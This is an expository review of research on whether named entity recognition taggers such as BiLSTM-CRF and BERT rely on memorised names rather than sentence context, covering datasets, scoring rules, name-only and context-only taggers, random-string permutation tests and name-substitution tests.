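# How named entity recognition models rely on names rather than context, and the tests that show it

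## What named entity recognition is and what evidence it can use

Named entity recognition (NER) is the task of finding the names in a text and giving each one a type, usually person, organisation or location, but sometimes a narrower one such as law or weapon. It is an early step in many programs that turn text into data. A search engine can use it to match pages to a query, and software that extracts events from the news must identify the people and places in a report before it can link them. A *tagger* is any model or program that does NER.

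Taggers have done well on standard tests for a long time. In the Message Understanding Conference evaluation of 1995, half of the twenty systems scored over 90 out of 100. The best reached 96.42, while two human annotators agreed with each other at 96.68, as Sundheim reported in *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation*. Yet many taggers lose accuracy when unfamiliar names replace the familiar ones in a sentence and the rest stays the same. Researchers disagree about what that loss means, and the answer depends on what evidence a sentence offers about its names and which part of that evidence a tagger uses.

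### Labels, mentions and scores

Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, illustrate the task with the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", which contains an organisation (U.N.), a person (Ekeus) and a location (Baghdad). Each occurrence of a name, with its boundaries and its type, is a *mention*.

Most taggers do not pick out mentions directly. They give every word a label, and the mentions follow from the labels. In the common BIO scheme, B marks the first word of a mention, I marks any later word of the same mention, and O marks a word outside all names:

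| U.N. | official | Ekeus | heads | for | Baghdad | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ORG | O | B-PER | O | O | B-LOC | O |

A two-word name such as "Nicholas Romanov" gets B-PER and then I-PER, which makes one mention. The B tag is needed when two names of the same type are adjacent, because with only I and O tags they would look like a single mention.

Scoring compares the tagger's mentions with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of predicted mentions that are right, and recall is the share of true mentions that the tagger found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Under the CoNLL rule, a mention is right only if its boundaries and type match exactly.

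The sentence "Aero Gare, which Gary LeGare founded in Mojave, California, sold the Sea Hawker" has five mentions: an organisation, a person, two locations and an aircraft of type "miscellaneous". Suppose a tagger gets Aero Gare, Gary LeGare and California right, misses Mojave, and marks only "Hawker" as the aircraft. Three of its four predicted mentions are correct, so precision is 3/4, recall is 3/5, and F1 is 67%.

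The same output can also be scored word by word. Eight words belong to names, and the tagger labelled six of them, all with the right type, so precision is 6/6, recall is 6/8 and F1 is 86%. This score is higher than the mention-level score even though the tagger's output has not changed. Word-level scoring can also lower a score, because a missed five-word name counts as one missed mention but five missed words. Taggers therefore cannot be compared by setting one's word-level score against another's mention-level score.

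Giving partial credit for boundaries also makes scores hard to compare. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.836 for one tagger under relaxed matching and 0.764 under exact matching. The 1995 figures are not comparable with CoNLL scores either, because they come from a scheme that scored a name's type and extent separately.

### The datasets

Five hand-labelled collections of English text recur in this research. CoNLL-2003 is the usual benchmark. It consists of Reuters news articles, with training articles from August 1996 and test articles from December 1996. Its fourth type, "miscellaneous", covers whatever doesn't fit the other three, including adjectives like "Italian" and the name of a car rally.

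MUC-6, the collection used in the 1995 evaluation, consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles. Chinchor and Sundheim (2003) released 318 of them with annotations in *Message Understanding Conference (MUC) 6*. The annotations mark three types of name, as well as dates, times, sums of money and percentages.

OntoNotes 5.0 is larger and more varied. Its English part comes from newswire, broadcasts, telephone calls and the web, among other sources (Weischedel, Palmer and colleagues, *OntoNotes Release 5.0*, 2013). *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) counts eighteen entity types in it. Several of them, such as dates and quantities, are not names. *Named Entity Recognition with Bidirectional LSTM-CNNs* (Chiu and Nichols, 2015) gives the sizes of the usual training and test portions.

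ACE2005, which Walker, Strassel and colleagues (2006) published as *ACE 2005 Multilingual Training Corpus*, also mixes news with weblogs, forums and conversation. Its annotators marked descriptions and pronouns as well as names, so "the president" and "he" count as mentions. In *A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2020) found that 58.4% of the mentions in ACE2005's test data also occur in its training data, a share called the *mention coverage*. Pronouns presumably raise it, because there are only a few different pronouns and each occurs often.

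Unlike the other datasets, WikiGold is too small to train a good tagger, so it serves mainly as a test of taggers trained elsewhere. Balasuriya, Ringland and colleagues (2009), in *Named Entity Recognition in Wikipedia*, labelled 145 Wikipedia articles with the four CoNLL types. About half of the names have more than one word, compared with 37% in the CoNLL training data, and many are names of songs, bands and sports clubs.

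| Dataset | Types | Size | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 (English) | person, organisation, location, miscellaneous | training: 203,621 tokens, 23,499 names; test: 46,435 tokens, 5,648 names | Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder |
| OntoNotes 5.0 (English) | 18 | training: 1,088,503 tokens, 81,828 mentions; test: 152,728 tokens, 11,257 mentions | Chiu and Nichols |
| MUC-6 | person, organisation, location; also dates, times, money, percentages | 318 articles released; 30 in the 1995 name test | Chinchor and Sundheim; Sundheim |
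| ACE2005 (English) | person, organisation, political unit, facility, location, weapon, vehicle | training: 18,739 mentions; test: 2,314 mentions | Lin and colleagues |
| WikiGold | as CoNLL-2003 | 39,007 tokens, 3,558 names | Balasuriya and colleagues |

Tokens are words and punctuation marks.

### Three kinds of tagger

The BiLSTM-CRF is a recurrent network with a label-sequence layer on top. In the version of Huang, Xu and Yu (2015), in *Bidirectional LSTM-CRF Models for Sequence Tagging*, each word enters as a list of numbers, its word vector. One network passes over the sentence from left to right and another from right to left, each carrying a memory from word to word (LSTM stands for long short-term memory). Between them they cover the whole sentence, and together they produce a score f for every possible label at every word. The final layer, a conditional random field or CRF, adds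 a score A for each pair of neighbouring labels, so that an unlikely pair such as B-PER followed by I-ORG drags the total down. A complete labelling y of the sentence scores

score(y) = Σₜ ( A[yₜ₋₁, yₜ] + f[yₜ, t] )

where t runs over the words, and a search by dynamic programming finds the labelling with the highest total. Huang and colleagues reported a mention-level F1 of 88.8 on CoNLL-2003, or 90.1 with the help of name lists. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*, rebuilt the design and reported 91.0, but at word level and with different word vectors. Nobody can tell from the two papers how much of the gap is progress.

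A pretrained encoder such as BERT is a network that has already learned to fill in missing words in a large body of unlabelled text. To turn it into a tagger, developers add a simple classification layer and train the whole network further on labelled sentences, which is called fine-tuning. *BERT* (2018) reports a test F1 of 92.8 on CoNLL-2003 for the larger version of the model. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, and the classifier labels each word using the vector of its first piece. Each vector combines information about the word and the text around it. This helps accuracy but makes it hard to tell whether the word or its context decided a label. Agarwal and colleagues call such representations "entangled".

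A large language model writes its answer as text. In one of the formats in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), the model copies the sentence with brackets around the names, and a small program then extracts the mentions. The prompt can contain instructions alone (zero-shot) or worked examples too (few-shot), and developers can also fine-tune the model. Scores vary widely between these methods. On the German datasets of *NER-D* (2026), a handful of mostly small models averaged exact-match F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.51 with instructions alone, and fine-tuning especially improved how they placed boundaries. On Japanese clinical text, the best zero-shot model reached a relaxed F1 of 0.337, while fine-tuned BERT taggers reached about 0.84. But Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, put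 hundreds of labelled examples in the prompt and matched or beat fully supervised BERT. Some of the zero-shot deficit may therefore come from labelling conventions that the instructions leave out, such as whether a title belongs to a name, rather than from the model misjudging names.

### Evidence in the name and evidence around it

In 1993 McDonald divided the evidence for a name's type into internal evidence, which lies in the name, and external evidence, which lies in the text around it. Agarwal and colleagues apply the distinction to modern taggers, using the sentence "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". A reader can tell from the name alone that Nicholas Romanov is a person, because Nicholas is a common first name and the capitalised word after it ends in "-ov", as many Slavic surnames do. These two clues are *name evidence*. The verb provides *context evidence*. Only a person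 can abdicate a throne, so any name in that position must be a person's.

Name evidence includes a name's capital letters and form, as well as any earlier exposure to the name. Systems can depend heavily on capitals. When the developers of the best 1995 system ran it on an all-capitals version of the test set, its score fell by nearly ten points, with the largest drop for organisations. Chiu and Nichols's recurrent tagger ignored capitals when it looked up word vectors, and adding information about which words had capitals raised its F1 on CoNLL-2003 from 88.2 to 90.7. Names of one type also tend to share a form, such as first name followed by surname, or a street name ending in "Road", which Lin and colleagues call *name regularity*.

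A name is *seen* if it also occurs in the training data and *unseen* if it does not, but pretrained word vectors make the distinction less clear. Agarwal and colleagues cite an older experiment that compared the nearest neighbours of "france" in two sets of vectors. In vectors learned from a small labelled dataset, the neighbours included "persuade" and "blackstock". In vectors learned from Wikipedia and Reuters, they were "austria", "belgium", "germany" and "italy". With the second set, a tagger whose training data mention France in effect has a strong hint about Belgium, even if those data never mention Belgium.

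Context evidence varies far more in strength. A *constraining context* allows only one entity type, whatever the name is. X must be a person in "My name is X", a place in "The flight to X leaves in two hours", and an organisation in "The CEO of X resigned". Many contexts constrain the type very little. In "Talks with X resumed on Monday", X could be a minister, a company or a country, so the type has to be inferred from the name.

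The name and its context can conflict. "Philadelphia" looks like a place, but in the sports reports of CoNLL-2003 it usually means a team, so the right label is organisation. A model shows *name regularity bias* when it follows the name even though the context indicates another type. To test how well each kind of evidence works alone, researchers build taggers that receive only the name or only the context.

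### Why a high score can hide a shortcut

An ordinary test score does not show which evidence a model used. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the shapes were in other positions, because it had learned where the shapes were and not what they looked like. A rule based on position and a rule based on shape would both perfectly fit the training pictures and any test pictures arranged the same way, so scores on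 those pictures could not have shown which one the network had learned. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, makes the same objection to the usual practice of splitting one dataset into a training part and a test part.

CoNLL-2003 is open to this problem. Its training and test articles are Reuters stories from about four months apart, and Agarwal and colleagues found that 64.6% of the name words in the test set also occur in the training set. On those words, a tagger that had memorised each name and its type could score as well as one that used the context. Context can also provide shortcuts. Nearly a third of the organisation mentions in the test set are in sports results like "France 0 Italy 1", a pattern that identifies teams very well in Reuters stories but never occurs in WikiGold. A test has to break the link between the cue and the answer to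 expose a shortcut. A *substitution test* does this for names by replacing them with others of the same type.

What counts as a shortcut depends on what one wanted the model to learn, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". In their best-known example, an image classifier recognises cows by the grass around them instead of by the animal itself. The complaint about taggers is the opposite, that they rely on the name instead of the context around it. Unlike the grass, though, the name is part of what the model has to identify.

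Some critics argue that taggers memorise names and neglect context, so their high scores overstate how well they can handle unfamiliar names. Others reply that names are legitimate evidence and often the best evidence in a sentence, so scores should be expected to drop when familiar names are removed. A narrower criticism applies only where the context is enough to determine an entity's type and the tagger ignores it.

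## The view that models learn names and neglect context

This view makes two claims, that most of a tagger's score comes from names and that taggers ignore context they could have used. Evidence for the first does not necessarily support the second, since a tagger might rely on names only because the sentences offer little else. The critics have stronger evidence for the first claim, and their case starts with programs that only memorise.

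### How far memorising gets

In *A Statistical Profile of the Named Entity Task* (1997), Palmer and Day asked how well a program would do if it only memorised the names in its training text. They took newswire in six languages, set aside about 450 names in each as a test, and counted how many also occurred in the remaining text. The share was 73.2% in Chinese but only 21.2% in English. The Chinese articles were very similar, and three words for China made up a fifth of all the locations, while the English articles came from the *Wall Street Journal* and covered many subjects. From these shares, plus an allowance for easy items such as dates and sums of money, Palmer and Day estimated that a memorising program would score about 72 on the Chinese text and 38 on the English. They warned that equal scores on two datasets may therefore not be comparable. A tagger that scores 80 on both texts would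 beat the memorising program by about 42 points in English but only 8 in Chinese.

The organisers of CoNLL-2003 built a baseline that listed every name with only one type in the training data and marked those names wherever they occurred in the test data, preferring the longest match. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder report a mention-level F1 of 59.6 for this baseline on the English test set, with a recall of 50.9, so the list alone found about half of the names. The best of the sixteen competing systems scored 88.8, and another, an early LSTM, scored only 60.2. On the German data, the list scored 30.3 and the best system 72.4.

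Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, compared a memorising program with three trained taggers on seven collections of news, conversation, web text and tweets. The trained taggers tended to do well where memorising worked well, whether or not the training and test texts came from the same source. All three were also much worse on unseen names, with an average F1 gap ranging from 22 points for the best tagger to 36 for the worst. Augenstein and colleagues concluded that memorisation, or something like it, accounts for much of what taggers achieve.

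That is only a correlation, though. News agencies write repeatedly about the same people and places, but they also write in regular, edited sentences, so a collection that is easy to memorise may be easy to tag for other reasons. To find out what a tagger gets from names, researchers have to test it without the names or with only the names.

### Taggers that receive only the name or only the context

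Agarwal and colleagues built a series of taggers that take different kinds of input, and scored them all word by word.

The simplest is a lookup table. It stores each word in the training data with its most frequent label and gives the word that label in the test data. Words that are new, or whose labels tie, get O. The next is a name-only tagger, a logistic regression that turns a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's vector into a probability for each label. It uses GloVe vectors, a published set learned from a very large crawl of the web. The tagger doesn't use neighbouring words, so it works like a lookup table that also covers words similar to those in the table.

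The context-only tagger is a BiLSTM-CRF with the word itself cut out. In the full version, both networks read word i before they produce its label scores. In the context-only version each network stops one word short, and the representation of the context is

cᵢ = [ lᵢ₋₁ ; rᵢ₊₁ ]

where lᵢ₋₁ is the state of the left-to-right network after the previous word, rᵢ₊₁ is the state of the right-to-left network after the following word, and the semicolon joins the two lists of numbers end to end. Word i never enters.

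BERT's vectors mix information about a word with information about its context, so the two can't be separated as cleanly. For the name-only version, Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on single words without sentences. For the context-only version, they used the ordinary fine-tuned model and, at test time, replaced one word at a time with a reserved symbol that gives no hint of the word's entity type.

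| Tagger | CoNLL-2003 | MUC-6 | WikiGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 67.7 | 65.2 | 39.8 |
| Name-only regression | 77.2 | 73.4 | 53.4 |
| Context-only BiLSTM-CRF | 59.8 | 61.1 | 30.2 |
| Full BiLSTM-CRF | 91.0 | 90.9 | 63.6 |
| Name-only BERT | 80.3 | 76.5 | 58.0 |
| Context-only BERT | 51.6 | 73.5 | 52.2 |
| Full BERT | 92.5 | 96.7 | 75.2 |

The figures are word-level F1. The taggers in the WikiGold column learned from the CoNLL-2003 training data.

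On CoNLL-2003, a regression that uses no sentence context scores within 14 points of the full BiLSTM-CRF, while the context-only tagger does worse than the lookup table. Another variant, which fed only word vectors into a CRF layer and adjusted them during training, scored 79.0. Its only context was what the CRF layer carries over from neighbouring words. The claim that taggers mostly learn names is based on these results, which strongly support it for CoNLL-2003.

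Much of this depends on how many test names the training data happen to contain. In MUC-6, as in CoNLL-2003, nearly two thirds of the words in test names also occur in the training data. For WikiGold and the CoNLL-2003 training data the share is 41.6%, and the recall of the lookup table falls from 56.6 to 28.5. (Palmer and Day's much lower figure for the *Wall Street Journal* counts whole names and comes from a smaller training set. When one counts words, a new person called Smith is partly seen if any other Smith was in the training data.)

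The context-only tagger coped no better with WikiGold than the lookup table did. Its score halved, from 59.8 to 30.2, which suggests that context is not the part of a tagger's knowledge that carries over to new text. One reason is that what it had learned from context was largely specific to CoNLL-2003. Sports results contain 25.9% of the organisation names in the CoNLL-2003 training set and many of those in its test set, but they never occur in WikiGold or MUC-6. MUC-6 has its own pattern, because its *Wall Street Journal* articles put "Mr." before people's names. In its test set, 35.1% of person names follow a title, compared with 2.6% in the CoNLL-2003 test set and 4.7% in WikiGold.

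Tests of taggers that read only the text on one side of a word show that the more useful side depends on the dataset. On CoNLL-2003, where sports reports put the match score after the team's name, taggers did better with the text after the word (56.6) than with the text before it (50.8). On MUC-6, they did better with the text before the word (64.7) than with the text after it (59.2) or even with both sides together. So some of what counts as "using context" in these experiments is relying on the writing conventions of one newspaper or one news agency's sports reports.

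Context-only BERT beat the lookup table by 8 points on MUC-6 and by 12 on WikiGold, although Agarwal and colleagues write that every context-only tagger did worse than the table. Their claim is true of the BiLSTM-CRF versions. BERT was at a disadvantage, because the BiLSTM-CRF had been trained to label words it could not see, whereas BERT was first given the reserved symbol in the test. On WikiGold, BERT found 76.2% of the name words, but only 39.7% of the words it labelled as names were labelled correctly. Its precision on CoNLL-2003 was similarly poor. If BERT had been fine-tuned with some words hidden, it might have learned that most hidden words are not names. Its score of 51.6 on CoNLL-2003 is therefore a poor estimate of how well it can use context.

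Two further features of the design bias the context-only scores in opposite directions. The first is that only one word is hidden at a time, so the tagger can still see the rest of a longer name. In one test sentence the hidden word is "Institute", and the tagger can still use "Yangon" before it and "of Technology" after it, which are part of the name rather than its context. To that extent, the scores overstate how well the tagger uses context, and the critics' case is stronger than the scores suggest.

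But hiding a word also hides its capital letter, the easiest sign that the word is a name. Agarwal and colleagues also scored their taggers on whether a word belongs to a name, ignoring the type. On CoNLL-2003, the name-only regression's score rose from 77.2 to 90.2, while the context-only BiLSTM-CRF's rose only from 59.8 to 66.5. Most of the context-only tagger's failures, then, were failures to tell names from ordinary words. In "Talks with X resumed", X might be "Iran" or "unions". A tagger that cannot tell which will lose points, even in sentences where the context would have settled the type once it knew that X was a name. The low scores show that context is a weak way to find names in English news, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it is a weak guide to a name's type.

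### What a tagger does when it has both

A tagger built to work without names can't show how an ordinary tagger weighs names against context. For that, Agarwal and colleagues built a BiLSTM-CRF with gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that scale how much of each input gets through. With w for the vector of the word and c for the vector of its context, the tagger computes

α = σ( U[w ; c] )

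β = σ( V[w ; c] )

combined vector = αw + βc

where U and V are learned weights and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The combined vector then goes on to the label scores. Because the gates depend on both inputs, the tagger can set them differently for every word. Their average values on CoNLL-2003 were as follows.

| | Context gate (β) | Word gate (α) |
|---|---|---|
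| Words in names, labelled correctly | 0.906 | 0.831 |
| Words in names, labelled wrongly | 0.906 | 0.651 |
| Ordinary words, labelled correctly | 0.613 | 0.897 |
| Ordinary words, labelled wrongly | 0.900 | 0.613 |

For words in names, the context gate is the same whether the label is right or wrong, while the word gate is much lower when the label is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues took this as a sign that taggers rely too heavily on the word.

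The gate values don't really support that conclusion. The context gate is higher than the word gate for words in names, but this is weak evidence too, because a gate of 0.9 on a vector of small numbers can matter less than a gate of 0.6 on a vector of large ones. The word gate would drop as it does if the tagger sensibly lowered it for unfamiliar words, whose vectors carry little information, and then made mistakes because the context was not enough. When the tagger mistakes an ordinary word for a name, its context gate is unusually high, which suggests that false alarms come from relying too much on context. The gates do show that the tagger is right more often when the word is informative. Agarwal and colleagues looked for a similar signal in BERT's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the vectors of the others, and found nothing they could interpret.

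Their oracle experiments test more directly whether taggers waste context. An oracle takes the answers of several taggers and picks the right one whenever any of them has it. An oracle over two taggers, one that reads only the text before a word and one that reads only the text after it, scored 75.3 on CoNLL-2003, against 59.8 for a single tagger that received both. On MUC-6 the scores were 85.3 and 61.1. An oracle over the context-only BiLSTM-CRF and context-only BERT scored 83.7 on CoNLL-2003, though neither model reached 60 alone. The two models evidently use different cues. In a sample of words that the BiLSTM-CRF got wrong, BERT was right about 53% of the time, and in a sample that the BiLSTM-CRF got right, BERT was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

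Some of these gains come from luck rather than from context that a better tagger could use. The oracle uses the correct labels to choose between two taggers' guesses. When the guesses differ, it gets two tries at the word, and with only five possible labels the extra try will sometimes be right by chance. Human-style reasoning would probably recover only part of the gain, since people who saw the sentence with the word blanked out could name the right label for fewer than a quarter of the context-only BiLSTM-CRF's errors.

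On CoNLL-2003, an oracle over the name-only and context-only versions of BERT scored 92.5, the same as full BERT. On WikiGold, the oracle scored 86.8 and full BERT only 75.2. Adding full BERT to the oracle raised the WikiGold score to 90.1. Context-only BERT is the same fine-tuned network as full BERT, with one word hidden. Agarwal and colleagues point out that hiding the word sometimes corrected a label that full BERT had got wrong. In those cases the network could get the type from the context, but the name overrode it, which is the critics' complaint. How often this happens is unclear, because the oracle score also includes words that only the name-only version got right.

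Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Generator*, blanked out either the names or the context in Chinese test text by setting the word vectors to zero. On CLUENER, a dataset with ten entity types, the F1 of a BERT tagger fell by 68 points without the names and by 14 without the context. For an LSTM tagger, the falls were 51 and 20 points. Both taggers lost more without the names, as in the English results, but the size of the difference is suspect. Blanking everything except the names makes their position obvious, so the tagger only has to decide their type. The study's two medical datasets had just one type, which removed even that decision, and on one of them BERT lost only 4 points without context.

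Zeng and colleagues argue that the name is reliably linked to the label and that context contains more of the accidental correlations, though they write the opposite in one sentence of their conclusion, apparently by mistake. They did not conclude that taggers neglect context, so the same measurement can evidently be used for or against that view.

### Replacing names with random strings

All tests that blank out words in the input to an already trained model have the same weakness, because the altered input is unlike anything in the model's training data. Lin and colleagues avoided this by altering both the training and test data and training a new tagger on each altered version. They used BERT with a CRF layer as the tagger and ACE2005 as the dataset.

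They made two kinds of change, which they illustrate with the name "Putin". In the original data, Putin concludes two days of talks in a training sentence and faces re-election in 2004 in a test sentence. A tagger can label the name correctly in the test sentence by having memorized it, by using its form, or by using the context, since only people face re-election.

*Name permutation* replaces each distinct name with a random string of words, the same one wherever the name occurs. "Putin" becomes "the united" in both the training and test sentences, and "Bush" becomes "analysts". The tagger can no longer use the form of the name, since nothing about "the united" suggests a person, but it can still learn from the training data that "the united" is a person.

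*Mention permutation* replaces each occurrence of a name with its own random string. For example, "Putin" becomes "the united" in the training sentence and "which girl" in the test sentence. Memorising the first string doesn't help the tagger recognise the second, so it can use only the context.

Lin and colleagues chose ACE2005 because its annotations include pronouns and descriptions as mentions. In CoNLL-2003, "Putin will face re-election" contains a mention, but "he will face re-election" does not. If random strings replaced the names, a tagger could not tell the two cases apart.

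| Training and test data | Form of names | Memory of names | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | usable | usable | 81.76 |
| Name permutation | removed | usable | 62.28 |
| Mention permutation | removed | removed | 51.58 |

The score fell by 24% under name permutation. Lin and colleagues report a fall of 34% under mention permutation, but their F1 figures give 37%. Some entity types were affected far more than others. The score for weapons fell from 74.7 to 33.3 under name permutation and to 9.4 under mention permutation, while the score for persons fell from 86.3 to 73.4 and 61.8. Pronouns probably reduced the drop for persons under name permutation, because "he" also becomes a fixed string, and it is so frequent that the tagger can easily memorise it.

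Because each tagger trained on the data it was tested on, these scores show how much a tagger can learn when name evidence is missing from the start. They do not show how a tagger trained on real names behaves when the names change, which tests with substitute real names measure. On this reading, 51.58 is not a damning score, because a tagger with no useful information about any name could still reach more than half of full marks from context alone.

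The breakdown by seen and unseen mentions is more awkward for taggers.

| | Precision, seen | Precision, unseen | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4 | 73.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
| Name permutation | 82.5 | 38.3 | 76.3 | 46.7 |

The tagger handles unseen mentions fairly well on the original data. After name permutation, its precision on seen mentions is nearly as high as before, although these are now gibberish, but its precision on unseen mentions is almost halved. So the original tagger's success on unseen names seems to depend largely on their form, and BERT can easily memorise arbitrary strings as names.

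Lin and colleagues then compared the two permutations on unseen mentions only. Although mention permutation takes away more, it raised precision from 38.3 to 49.4 and recall from 46.7 to 54.0, with gains in all four entity types that they report separately. Their explanation is that training does little to make a tagger learn from context when it can get most examples right by memorising. When memorising stops working, the tagger has to learn context patterns, which help with unseen mentions. If that is right, high mention coverage in a training set both inflates the score and makes the tagger worse at unseen names, which matter most in practice.

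This is the most interesting result in the critics' favour, but the comparison behind it is flawed because the two taggers were scored on different mentions. Under name permutation, the unseen mentions are the roughly four in ten whose names were missing from the original training data, while under mention permutation almost every mention is unseen, including what used to be "he" and "Bush". Consistent with this, the precision and recall that Lin and colleagues report for unseen mentions under mention permutation give an F1 of 51.6, the same as for the whole test set. If pronouns and famous names tend to appear in more informative contexts than obscure names, the mention-permutation tagger had an easier test, which could explain some or all of the gain. Scoring both taggers on the same four in ten mentions would settle whether it does.

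The idea has nevertheless become popular. In *MINER*, Wang, Dou and colleagues (2022) assume that taggers rely too much on names, and design a training method to discourage memorising them. This assumption may not hold for large language models, since *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* concludes that these models do not depend on memorised pairs of names and labels.

Lin and colleagues also asked whether taggers need more names or more contexts to learn from. In *context reduction* they kept only a fraction of the training sentences, copied them until the dataset was as large as before, and filled the copies with the original names, so that every name still appeared as often as before. In *mention reduction* they kept all the sentences but filled them with only a fraction of the names. For persons, organisations and political units, scores stopped improving noticeably once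 the tagger had about 30% of the sentences, whereas more names kept helping.

Lin and colleagues infer that BERT needs only a moderate number of sentences to learn the context patterns, and that further training data mainly teach it more about names. The plateau would fit equally well with a model that relies on names and ignores context, since more contexts would not improve such a model. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the names in the test set were intact.

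### Whether random strings are a fair test

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, accept that taggers rely too much on names but object to showing this by replacing names with random strings. In their example, "James won the league", only "James" indicates a person. With a random string in its place, the winner could just as well be a club, so a tagger that answers "organisation" is marked wrong for a reasonable guess. A low score on such data therefore mixes cases where the tagger didn't use the context with cases where the context didn't indicate the entity type.

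Ghaddar and colleagues also object that BERT was pretrained on real text, and a sentence in which "which girl" faces re-election is unlike anything in that text. Some of the fall in score may come from this mismatch. They add that nobody knows how random strings interact with other known difficulties, such as deciding where a name begins and ends. This boundary problem seems especially important for ACE2005, because a string of ordinary lower-case words has no capitals to show where it starts or stops, and Lin and colleagues used a version of BERT that ignores capitals in any case.

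Lin and colleagues had anticipated the problem of ambiguity. They grant that name permutation makes some mentions impossible to classify from the sentence alone, but reply that such cases are very common outside the standard datasets. For example, a post saying that "La La Land" is great doesn't indicate what it is, so a reader has to know already that it is a film. Such cases come up constantly in tagging films, songs and books.

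This gives some support to the claim that the test is realistic, but it undermines the claim that taggers neglect context. If the reader has to know the film, the context was not sufficient, so a tagger that failed on the example did not fail by neglecting context. The example is better evidence that taggers need to know more names.

Lin and colleagues also tested real names with little regularity. They collected Wikipedia sentences that mention films, television series, songs and books, and trained a tagger on 5,000 of them. The training data covered only 27% of the test mentions. Precision was 87.4 on seen titles and 66.6 on unseen ones, and recall was 86.3 and 71.1. The gap is substantial but much smaller than with random strings. They attribute the smaller gap partly to capital letters and partly to Wikipedia's formal style, in which phrases like "in the film" often introduce a title.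 Real names with weak regularity are evidently easier to tag than random strings, so the permutation scores exaggerate how badly a tagger would do on such names.

Despite their objections, Ghaddar and colleagues ran their own permutation test, which may be better evidence for the critics than the original. They took a large BERT model fine-tuned on ordinary CoNLL-2003 data and shuffled the names in the test set without regard to type, so that a place name could replace a person's name and still be labeled a person. They did not retrain the model on shuffled data, and its F1 fell from 92.8 on the ordinary test set to 25.5 on the shuffled one.

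The score of 25.5 is hard to interpret by itself because nobody knows the best possible score on the shuffled set. If "Madrid" replaces "James" in the sentence about the league, for example, no reader would call it a person. But the best possible score must be well above 25.5. When Ghaddar and colleagues changed how they fine-tuned the same model to make it attend more to context, it scored 38.6 on the same shuffled sentences and still reached 92.8 on the ordinary ones. The extra 13 points came from context that the ordinary model had available but did not use.

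## What happens when the names in a test set are replaced

A substitution test replaces the names in ordinary test sentences with other real names of the same type. This avoids the unnatural sentences that random strings and shuffled types produce. Unlike permutation with retraining, it leaves the tagger unchanged.

A sentence from the CoNLL-2003 test set illustrates the procedure: "Bottom team Reggiana are also without a suspended defender, German Dietmar Beiersdorfer."

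1. Train a tagger on the unaltered training data, and change nothing in it afterwards.
2. Run it on the original test sentences and record its F1.
3. Replace each name in the test sentences with another of the same type and carry the labels over. "Reggiana" becomes "Hyderabad" and keeps its B-ORG label. "Dietmar Beiersdorfer" becomes "Navneet Nedungadi" and keeps B-PER and I-PER. The other words stay as they were.
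4. Run the same tagger on the new sentences, score it by the same rule, and compare the two scores.

A BiLSTM-CRF labelled every name in the original sentence correctly. In the new version it still recognised the player but labelled Hyderabad as a location. Only the names had changed, so the new names must have caused the error, but it is less clear that their unfamiliarity was to blame. Hyderabad is a large city, so its name is associated with the wrong label, while "Reggiana" had no such association. The choice of replacement names therefore strongly affects what a substitution test measures.

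### Names from fifteen countries

*Entity-Switched Datasets* (2020) is by Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues, who also built the name-only and context-only taggers. They collected 20 common first names and 10 common family names for each of the fifteen most populous countries, mostly from Wikipedia and baby-name websites, and paired each first name with a random family name. They made two lists for China, one for the mainland and one for Taiwan. They also made two for the United States, one of common names like John Smith and a "difficult" one with Native American and African American names and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown.

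They then replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with the same name and scored the taggers, repeating this for each of 20 names. Full names replaced full names, and surnames replaced surnames. The table gives the average word-level scores for persons.

| Names of persons | BERT precision | BERT recall | BERT F1 | BiLSTM-CRF F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 96.7 |
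| US, common | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 98.2 |
| India | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.0 |
| Ethiopia | 98.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 96.6 |
| US, difficult | 98.1 | 88.5 | 92.3 | 90.2 |
| Indonesia | 97.8 | 85.8 | 92.0 | 88.7 |
| Vietnam | 98.0 | 84.2 | 89.8 | 84.2 |

On the newswire part of OntoNotes, BERT's F1 on persons went from 96.9 to 96.6 with Indian names and to 90.5 with Vietnamese ones.

BERT's precision hardly changes, but this was almost guaranteed. The words it wrongly labels as people are other words, such as place names, and those were the same in every version of the test set. Only recall is therefore useful for measuring the effect of replacing the names.

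Replacing names can also improve results. With common American names, BERT missed 0.3% of the words in persons' names, compared with 1.9% in the original test set. The contexts were identical, so most of the original misses occurred because the name was hard for BERT and the context did not make up for it. This supports the claim that taggers rely on names. It also means that the original benchmark score depends on the mixture of easy and hard names that Reuters happened to print in December 1996.

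However, a near-perfect score on "Chris Collins" doesn't show much skill. Only people are given that name in these test sets, so a tagger that had memorized "Chris" and "Collins" as person words would find every one of them without using the rest of the sentence.

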